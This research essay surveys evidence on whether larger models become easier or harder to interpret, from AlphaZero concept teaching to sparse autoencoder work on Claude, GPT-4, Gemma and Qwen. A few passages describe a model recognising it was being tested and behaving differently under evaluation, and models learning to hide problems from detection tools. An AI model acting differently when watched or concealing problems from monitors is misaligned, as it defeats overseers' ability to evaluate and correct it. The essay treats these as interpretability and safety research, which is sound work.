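In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White stands better after this sacrifice but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching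 and two afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the teaching may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers made that comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. The scores are good evidence that the players learned something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

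### Whether a teachable concept is uninterpretable

It seems odd to call an alien concept uninterpretable if a person can learn it from a few examples, but it still belongs on the downward slope as Olah pictured it, where concepts are very useful but take increasing work to absorb. The AlphaZero concepts seem to be near the top of that slope. They mostly combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play. The people who learned them were among the best players in the world, and they still missed about half of the new puzzles.

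The study cannot show how far past the peak people could still understand a model's concepts, because the researchers kept only concepts that a student network could learn. Many of the discarded candidates may have been useless or applied to a single position, but others could be sound concepts that are very hard to teach. Schut and colleagues add that teaching such concepts in other fields may require new language.

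People can also use a concept without being able to describe it. The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers acknowledged that their written descriptions might not fully capture the concepts. A safety auditor would need a description that does, to predict what a model will do in untested situations.

Hubinger, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, suggested that interpretability declines after the peak only because a human is doing the overseeing. He thought it plausible that interpretability would keep rising or level off with an amplified overseer, roughly a person assisted by AI systems. The student networks give this some support, since they learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples. But the person would then depend on an AI's account of concepts the person does not share, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that this would make it easier for a system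 to mislead people. A grandmaster can check AlphaZero's idea by playing out the moves, but most domains where an audit would matter have no equally quick check.

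## The view that there is no single peak to pass

A third view is that a model's readability depends mostly on things other than its strength, such as the kind of data, the training method and what a researcher wants to know. People who place frontier models before the peak and people who place them after it both assume that one curve fits every kind of network and that a model's strength determines its position on that curve. If the third view is right, a new model can be easier or harder to understand than the last one without moving towards or away from any peak.

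### Small transformers and small image models

In the exchange that prompted *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda doubted the valley and also concluded that image networks and language transformers have different diagrams. His reason was that one-layer transformers are easier to read than large ones.

The reply that one-layer transformers belong at the far left of the curve, beside linear regression, is not entirely satisfying. According to Olah, a single hidden layer is enough to put a digit classifier in the valley, so the reply needs an explanation of why one transformer layer does not do the same.

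One commenter's possible explanation is that discrete inputs, such as tokens, lend themselves to clean, logical algorithms. He based this guess on a tiny model for modular addition, which he had found very clean. An image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into meaningful features before it can do anything else. He admitted that he might be reading too much into a few cases, but if he is right, interpretability depends on the type of input as well as the model's strength, and a single curve cannot cover both images and text.

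Nanda's objection concerns only the left side of the graph. Large language models could still become easier to interpret later and have their own peak.

### Olah's other explanations

Olah also doubted that limited capacity was the only explanation. In his comment under the same post, he listed the image models behind his impression in order of strength. He placed larger networks for digits and small pictures, which were perhaps slightly easier to read, between the digit classifier with one hidden layer and AlexNet. The data became harder as the models became stronger, so either change could have caused the improvement.

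One of his alternative explanations is overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns. AlexNet and InceptionV1 may have cleaner features because they learned from a large photo collection, which is harder to overfit than a set of digits. Jacob Hilton's finding that more diverse data gave more interpretable features fits this explanation at least as well as the original one. If so, a strong model trained on too little data could be less interpretable than a weaker model trained on plenty.

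Another possible explanation is superposition. Networks with more neurons may sometimes store fewer features in superposition, which would give each neuron a clearer meaning. The stronger model would then be easier to interpret without having formed better concepts, and a tool that separates overlapping features, such as an SAE, should remove much of the difference.

These causes could also reinforce one another. An overfitted feature responds to a very specific case, so it is rarely active, which makes it among the easiest to store in superposition. The makeshift rules of a weak model might also rely heavily on superposition. Olah acknowledged that the pattern might be specific to vision models, or to the ones he had studied.

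He thought superposition was "really the driving force" in language models, because their features are usually active much more rarely than those of vision models. This weakens the case for applying his curve to language models. Limited capacity would explain why readability rises as models approach the human level, but superposition gives no reason for the rise to stop there.

### Testing people's understanding of image models

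*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) directly tested how well people understood nine image classifiers. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million images to 400 million. The smallest and oldest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Olah had found so readable. His evidence for rising interpretability stopped at that network, so the other eight extended the comparison to larger, newer models.

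The researchers picked 84 units (neurons or groups of neurons) at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to say which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

People shown real photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every model, although the models' accuracy at classifying images varied from about 60% to 85%. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Models whose decisions resembled people's were no easier to understand either. Even the 80% figure overstates how interpretable the models are. When the researchers repeated the test on two of them, using new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations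 instead of the extremes, scores dropped sharply.

This is evidence against the view that interpretability kept rising beyond InceptionV1, but only for single units. Olah's list suggests that superposition could have hidden any improvement in the concepts themselves.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, also found a flaw in the task. Participants can answer correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, participants still scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. The order of the two models reversed when the researchers measured scores from these baselines instead of 50%.

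Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test with no wrong answer to eliminate, and they used SAE features instead of single units. They studied six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from images alone or from images with captions. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the features that mattered most to each model's classification of the same 559 images.

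In one task, participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. Between those points, the score rises linearly with the spot's activation percentile within the image. In the other task, participants described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The table shows the median scores. ViT-S is smaller than the other five models, which are all the same size.

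| Model | Learned from | Location score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, although they were generally better at classifying images. Across the six models, the correlation between the location score and performance was −0.48 for classification, −0.54 for dividing an image into labelled regions, and 0.12 for grouping the parts of an object. None of these was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are unrelated. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation has to exceed roughly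 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so the results are also compatible with a moderate decline in interpretability.

The concentration of a feature's activity within an image predicted the location score better, with a correlation of 0.91. DINOv3 supports the idea that training can change this. Its training encourages concentrated features, and it was among both the most capable models and the most interpretable foundation models. The caution about sample size applies here too.

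Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do well partly because they have "superhuman" features, which are useful but hard for people to understand. Models past the peak would have such features. However, the researchers describe many of these features as spread over large regions, mixing an object with its surroundings. Such a feature could be a sound concept that people lack or a muddle of several familiar ones, and the test was not designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

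Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. A model can feel easier to understand than it is, so any ranking based on impressions, including Olah's, may be unreliable.

### Training models to be readable

If training affects a model's readability more than its strength does, developers should be able to train models to be readable. Guide Labs, which builds and sells such models, has tried this with language models. Its paper *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the company's models became more interpretable as they grew, contrary to what most people expect.

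The company first labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people understand. It then placed a concept module between the transformer's last layer and the step that chooses the next token. The module rewrites the transformer's final representation as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ contains concepts from the labelled library, û contains other concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is the remainder. The last step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of three contributions. A score of 6 for the token "Paris" might consist of 4 from labelled concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

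Guide Labs measured how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts, how well it keeps them separate from the discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of the remainder, and how closely the words that a concept promotes match its label. It fitted each measure m with the formula

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^(−α) + A_D D^(−β))

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and e is the value that the measure approaches with scale. The exponents α and β determine how quickly more parameters and more data bring it there. All four measures improved with scale. Extra parameters mainly helped the module to detect and separate concepts, while extra data mainly brought concepts closer to their labels.

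The formula explained between 62% and 94% of the variation in the measures, compared with 49% to 75% for a formula that used only total computing power. Two models trained with the same computing power can therefore differ in readability in a predictable way. Guide Labs then checked its forecasts on a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. Three measures were close to the forecast and the fourth was better. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), adds that the loss in performance was small and did not grow with model size. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power.

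The forecast for Steerling-8B makes this more than a curve fitted to old data, but the measures test an interface that the company trained the models to provide, so it is not very surprising that larger models do better on them. The module also sits after the transformer's layers, so it shows which concepts contribute to a token but not how the layers arrived at them. Because the labelled library contains only human concepts, an alien abstraction would have to be among the discovered concepts or in the remainder. A larger share of predictions passing through the module therefore does not guarantee that people understand a larger share of the model.

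Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's computation easier to follow by forcing most of its weights to be zero during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code this way, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many other neurons.

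The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average activation while keeping its performance above a set standard. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model needs it.

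Another circuit, for closing nested lists, averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, so studying a readable model can teach researchers something about ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues found that readability could fall or rise as capability increased, depending on which setting they changed. When they set more weights to zero in a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. When they enlarged a model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both its circuits and its predictions improved. These results are difficult to reconcile with a curve on which capability alone determines readability.

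A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the result from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Researchers have learned little about ordinary frontier models from either approach. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect to train one at the frontier. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In an early attempt to explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model with links that translate between its activations and the dense model's. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to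 choose the other mark. A test on another task had a weaker effect, and the dense model had only four layers.

The results show that two equally strong models can differ greatly in readability. Models trained in the usual way could still follow their own curve, with a peak that nobody has located yet.

### The number and the fraction of mechanisms understood

As models grow, the amount that people understand about a model and the share they understand can move in different directions, and so can other quantities. The invented figures below add two more quantities and show how three models could produce several different curves. A mechanism here is any part of a model that does one identifiable job.

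| Model | Mechanisms | Understood | Fraction understood | Not understood | Share of everyday predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 | 70% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 1,600 | 50% |
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 45,000 | 80% |

The number of mechanisms understood rises and the fraction falls, but the last column falls and then rises, as it would for models crossing the valley. It can recover because the mechanisms researchers understand in the large model may be the ones it uses most. Someone who wants to explain ordinary behaviour would find the large model the most readable of the three, but an auditor looking for one rare and dangerous mechanism would have 45,000 mechanisms left to check, compared with 40 in the small model.

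Nobody can yet fill in such a table for a real frontier model, because nobody knows how many mechanisms it has. Anyone who claims that newer models are easier or harder to understand therefore has to specify which of these quantities they mean.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped that his field would reverse-engineer whole models, but he no longer treats completeness as the goal. Wiblin described this change of mind in his introduction to an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025. Wiblin suggested there that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if they have other methods to fill the gaps.

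In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda based his case partly on Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but only because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers recorded its activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and they could evaluate it again. Nanda noted that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this.

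Nanda also drew on the experience of his team, which spent most of 2024 on SAEs. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve how well SAEs reconstructed activations in an interpretable form, and Nanda thought he had learned little from this. The team made more progress once it asked what SAEs were useful for. It found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

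He now recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but his team aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

This approach makes a model's place on the curve less important. The method used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 requires researchers to find a direction for one concept, which could be possible even if most of the model's circuits were unreadable. It is unclear how long such methods will keep working as models change.

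Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, defended full reverse engineering a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself, not OpenAI. He compared partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it is about to fail, which matters because future AI will probably differ a great deal from today's models.

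Gao disputed the idea that ambitious research lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can, for example, replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time. Gao also compared the weight-sparse models with a circuit from 2022. That circuit contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He conceded that the comparison is imperfect because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one.

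One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model inherits much of the detail of the world, which no person can hold in mind. The commenter added that even a complete answer to a single question about a model would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. Another commenter defended Gao's aim, arguing that pragmatic tools are inherently limited because developers who train a model until a tool no longer detects a problem may teach the model to hide the problem. A separate post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that proxy tasks reward whichever method scores best, even if nobody learns anything about the model from it.

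Gao accepted that full understanding might be impossible. In the weight-sparse study, he and his colleagues had already suggested that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Such models would be hard to interpret even if all their concepts were familiar.

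## How much of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma dictionary learning has recovered

If stronger models compute in ways that are hard to describe simply, dictionary learning should recover a smaller share of each new model. If models are still approaching the peak, their features should become cleaner, and a big enough dictionary should recover most of them. Before 2024, researchers had little evidence for either prediction because they had trained SAEs mainly on small models. Anthropic and OpenAI then trained much larger SAEs on their commercial models.

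### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations there, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average.

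Many of the features turned out to be dead, meaning that they were not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 12 times as many working features. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features for this model therefore includes dead features.

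Some of the working features were abstract. One was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The researchers tested its effect by steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. Setting the feature high made the model produce an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value and gave the model faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

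Another feature was active on functions that add two numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function. When the researchers forced it on during a multiplication, the model answered that 1 times 2 was 3. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they showed. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

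SAEs on a one-layer model had found much shallower features, such as one that predicted biology nouns after "the". One would expect this contrast on the rising slope before the peak. But Templeton and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the deeper features are. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to explain. That result supports using SAEs, but it doesn't show whether Claude's features are clearer than a weaker model's.

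The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. In the original paper, Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that features become less specific at weaker activations, but argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of steering, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, who needs to know what a feature does in ordinary text.

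### Missing features and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether concepts Claude 3 Sonnet could recall had their own features. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. For each concept, the researchers gave the model a relevant prompt, took the five most active features and had Claude explain them. A person then judged whether any of the explanations was specific to that concept. Even in the largest dictionary, only about 60% of the boroughs had their own feature.

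To find out why some concepts were missing, the researchers examined 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in each category. Common ones almost always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of inclusion was slightly below

1 / (number of features in use)

For the largest dictionary, this is about one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features.

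The computing power needed to train an SAE is proportional to its number of features multiplied by the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues reasoned that the data might have to grow in proportion to the features. If so, going from 12 million working features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would also take 83 times as much data, and therefore nearly 7,000 times the computing power.

The missing 40% of boroughs may still have been represented in the reconstructed activations through combinations of other features. For example, a model can identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. A larger dictionary can also contain more features without covering more concepts. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the two larger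 dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

The link with frequency is good evidence that many missing features represent familiar but rare things. This link would be hard to explain if Claude's concepts had generally become alien to humans. But the researchers tested only concepts with ordinary one-word names, so they could not have found alien abstractions among the missing features.

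### The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model.

Their SAE's encoder keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty to keep activations sparse. If k is 2 and the encoder computes 7, 2 and 5 for three features, it keeps the 7 and the 5. This lets researchers set the sparsity directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking every activation. The team also reduced the number of dead features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features to predict what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary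 were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these measures. Most of the dead features in the Claude dictionary were therefore probably due to how the dictionary was trained rather than to Claude itself.

Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error followed a regular pattern. With n features in the dictionary, k of them active at once, the share of variance left unexplained was approximately

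exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k, so it is a floor that adding features does not lower. The table gives the formula's predicted values.

| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained with k = 32 | Unexplained with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 47% | 39% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% |
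| 16,777,216 | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The researchers plotted this fit for dictionaries of tens to hundreds of thousands of features, so the last three rows are extrapolations. If they are roughly right, any larger dictionary would still miss more than half of what a 16-million-feature dictionary misses. Gao and colleagues suggested that this remaining error might come from noise or from other kinds of structure in the activations.

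A second fit relates the unexplained share to C, the compute used for the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. The share is about 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084), which is 24% when C is one hundred-thousandth. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 18% of the part above the 0.09 floor, so halving that part takes roughly 3,800 times as much compute.

Lower error is not always an improvement. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, and its perfect reconstruction means that the fitted error floor cannot hold at every dictionary size.

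### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to the curve. They trained SAEs with k fixed at 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design, from much smaller ones up to GPT-4 itself. For larger subject models, the SAE needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

On this measure, features get harder to recover as a model grows. However, the experiment cannot distinguish a model with stranger concepts from one with more concepts. Suppose a small model uses 30 concepts to represent a typical token and a large one uses 90, all of them familiar. An SAE limited to 32 features per token would reconstruct the small model's activations well and the large one's badly. Rarer concepts would have a similar effect, because they need a larger dictionary. A model whose interpretability is still rising could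 therefore produce the same result as one past the peak.

Gao and colleagues also reported that many of the features they inspected, especially in GPT-4, were active on too many unrelated things. Since they had trained SAEs on the much weaker GPT-2 small as well, this hints that feature quality declines as models get larger. But they didn't give a figure for either model, and they thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might solve the problem.

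### What 10% of GPT-4's compute means

An SAE with a modest reconstruction error could still lose the information a model needs. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

Some invented losses make this easier to interpret. Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 1.80, where lower is better, and a model of the same design trained with a tenth of the computing power has a loss of 2.00. GPT-4 with the reconstruction would then also have a loss of about 2.00. An older measure compares the reconstruction with the result of setting the residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. If the loss in that case were 12.90, the SAE would recover

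(12.90 − 2.00) / (12.90 − 1.80) = 98.2%

of the difference. This is the score Gao and colleagues report on the older measure. The same SAE can therefore look almost perfect on one scale while undoing nine-tenths of the training compute on the other.

The compute figure is more informative because training has diminishing returns. In the example, the last 90% of GPT-4's training compute improved its predictions by only 0.20, but that improvement sets GPT-4 apart from weaker models. A researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4 has concepts that weaker models lack would be most interested in the ones behind that improvement, and the SAE's errors make GPT-4's predictions worse by about the same amount.

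The 10% figure does not measure how much of GPT-4 researchers understand. The SAE may make GPT-4 slightly worse at everything, including simple things that the weaker model can also do. The reconstruction replaces only one layer, so the rest of the model remains unexplained. Like variance explained, the test does not depend on whether anyone can interpret the features.

A billion-feature dictionary for GPT-4 would probably take less computing power than the estimate for Claude implies. Gao and colleagues found that the data an SAE needs before it stops improving grows more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as n^0.65. At that rate, going from 16 million features to a billion would take about 900 times the computing power. They warn that this pattern must eventually break down, because each feature would otherwise receive almost no training.

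### The Gemma dictionaries

Most researchers outside the companies couldn't repeat this work. They had no access to Claude's or GPT-4's activations, and training many SAEs was expensive even with an open model. Google DeepMind therefore released a large set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024).

Coverage was much thinner for the largest model. The model card, *gemma scope*, lists dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072 features for every layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, and dictionaries of about a million features for three layers. The 27-billion-parameter model had dictionaries for only three of its 46 layers, each with 131,072 features. Researchers therefore could not use them to compare the two models layer by layer through most of their depth.

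Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, for both the original and the instruction-tuned version of each model. The release also contains transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. Google DeepMind (2025) proposed using the tools to look for differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

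Applying the same method to five sizes of one model family is close to an ideal test of whether features get harder to recover as models grow. The best available evidence on the quality of those features, though, comes from *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose aim was instead to train language models to describe features. To do this, the researchers first had to find features that already had good explanations.

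Among 200 random features from the middle layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, 155 (77.5%) had no coherent pattern in the texts that activated them most strongly. Another 22 had a pattern but a wrong explanation on Neuronpedia, a public reference site for features. Only 23 (11.5%) had both a coherent pattern and an accurate explanation. This is far less encouraging than the hand-picked examples from Claude. Nobody checked a smaller Gemma model in the same way, so the result doesn't show a trend with model size.

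### Feature quality across three sizes of Gemma

Meng and colleagues then used a language model to filter features from the 1-billion-, 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, which allows a rougher comparison. A feature passed if the language model judged its activations consistent and its explanation specific and accurate. The researchers set aside 2,200 of the passing features in each dictionary for testing and trained on up to 48,000 of the rest, or up to 24,000 or 12,000 if too few were available. The size of the largest training set for each dictionary therefore gives a range for how many of its roughly 262,000 features passed.

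| Position in the model | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of the way through | 10–19% | 10–19% | 19% or more |
| Halfway | 5–10% | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| About two-thirds | 10–19% | 10–19% | 10–19% |
| Near the end | 19% or more | 19% or more | 10–19% |

These ranges show no consistent change with model size. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than the others in layers near the start and worse in layers near the end. Layer position made a clearer difference. All three models did worst at the halfway point, which is the layer the researchers inspected by hand, so inspecting an earlier layer might have produced a better result.

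The ranges in this comparison are wide enough to hide a moderate trend. The filter rejected features with missing or poor explanations on Neuronpedia as well as those with incoherent patterns, so the low percentages do not measure the share of Gemma's concepts that people could understand. Dictionaries of equal size may also suit a small model better, since a large one probably has more features to recover.

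Larger models seem to do better in Meng and colleagues' main experiment, which trained each Gemma model to describe its own features and then checked whether the descriptions agreed with existing explanations. Agreement was 17.6% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 37.6% for the 4-billion model and 51.0% for the 27-billion model, using 24,000 training features and layers about a quarter of the way through each model.

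A larger model may simply be better at writing descriptions. In a test of transfer between models, the 27-billion-parameter model also described the smaller models' features, using a learned translation between their activations. Agreement was 18.2% for the 1-billion model's features and 32.8% for the 4-billion model's, so the stronger describer made little difference. This suggests that the larger models' features really were easier to put into words, but the translation may have lost information, or the 27-billion model may have adapted to its own features during training. The test included only features that had passed the filter, so the scores don't cover the majority that failed.

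### Qwen-Scope and other dictionaries of 2026

In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models received similar coverage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main open releases. Qwen-Scope covers the residual stream at every layer of models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Its dictionaries have about 32,000 to 80,000 features. The paper adds dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and for the first nine layers of an 8-billion-parameter model.

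| Subject model | Layers covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One | 1 million to 34 million |
| GPT-4 | One | 16 million |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | All | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Gemma 3, up to 27 billion | All | About 16,000 and 262,000 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (Qwen-Scope) | All | About 32,000 to 80,000 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned, 1.7 and 4 billion | All | 16,000 to 65,000 |

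The later projects used smaller dictionaries to cover whole models. Their results are useful for studying how features change from layer to layer, but less useful for determining how much of a frontier model a sufficiently large dictionary could recover. If the relationship between dictionary size and concept frequency that Templeton and colleagues found also holds for Qwen, a dictionary of 80,000 features would usually miss any concept that appears less than about once in 80,000 tokens.

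He and colleagues' results also show that a score can depend heavily on which part of the model is tested. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing activations with reconstructions did little damage in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and then gradually less in deeper layers. On attention outputs, a dictionary of 65,000 features was less reliable than one of 16,000 at the same sparsity. The researchers suggested that the larger dictionary may split stable features into inconsistent fragments. If so, using a larger dictionary would make a model look harder to interpret.

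Despite the title of their paper, He and colleagues did not broadly evaluate whether people can interpret the features, leaving that to future work. They did show that strengthening one feature raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 68.5% to 95% on a standard set of unsafe requests, and from about 3% to 52% on safe requests. This partly achieved the aim of making the model refuse everything, but a developer who wanted a safer model would need a more selective feature.

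### SAEs against simple probes

By the time DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, Nanda's team there had become less enthusiastic about SAEs because simpler methods had done better on concepts that researchers could name in advance. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team had deprioritized fundamental SAE research but still hoped the dictionaries would be useful to others.

The usual simple way to detect a concept is with a linear probe, the kind of weighted sum that McGrath and colleagues used to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero. A probe has an advantage over an SAE feature because researchers train it on labelled examples of a single concept. An SAE has to divide its dictionary among everything in its training text, and it isn't trained to find the particular concepts researchers later look for. A few hundred labelled examples might be enough to train a probe for a concept too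 rare to have its own SAE feature.

Gao and colleagues had earlier compared SAE features with single dimensions of the residual stream, which are much weaker competitors than a full probe that can combine all the dimensions. They took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. GPT-4's SAE features did better than the single dimensions, and they improved as training went on, although the SAE never received the answers.

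Nanda accepts the main defence of SAEs, which is that they can reveal unexpected concepts. This matters for the curve because a probe can find only concepts for which a person can label examples. The evidence on steering is more mixed than DeepMind's change of priorities might suggest. Nanda and his colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AxBench, in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, but also a paper from the same year arguing that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features.

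When a probe detects a human concept that an SAE misses, the model must contain usable information about that concept which the SAE failed to capture. DeepMind's finding therefore counts against SAEs, though it is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes that models still use human concepts. It helps little with alien abstractions, because only SAEs, the weaker tool, can look for them.

### What each view can claim from this record

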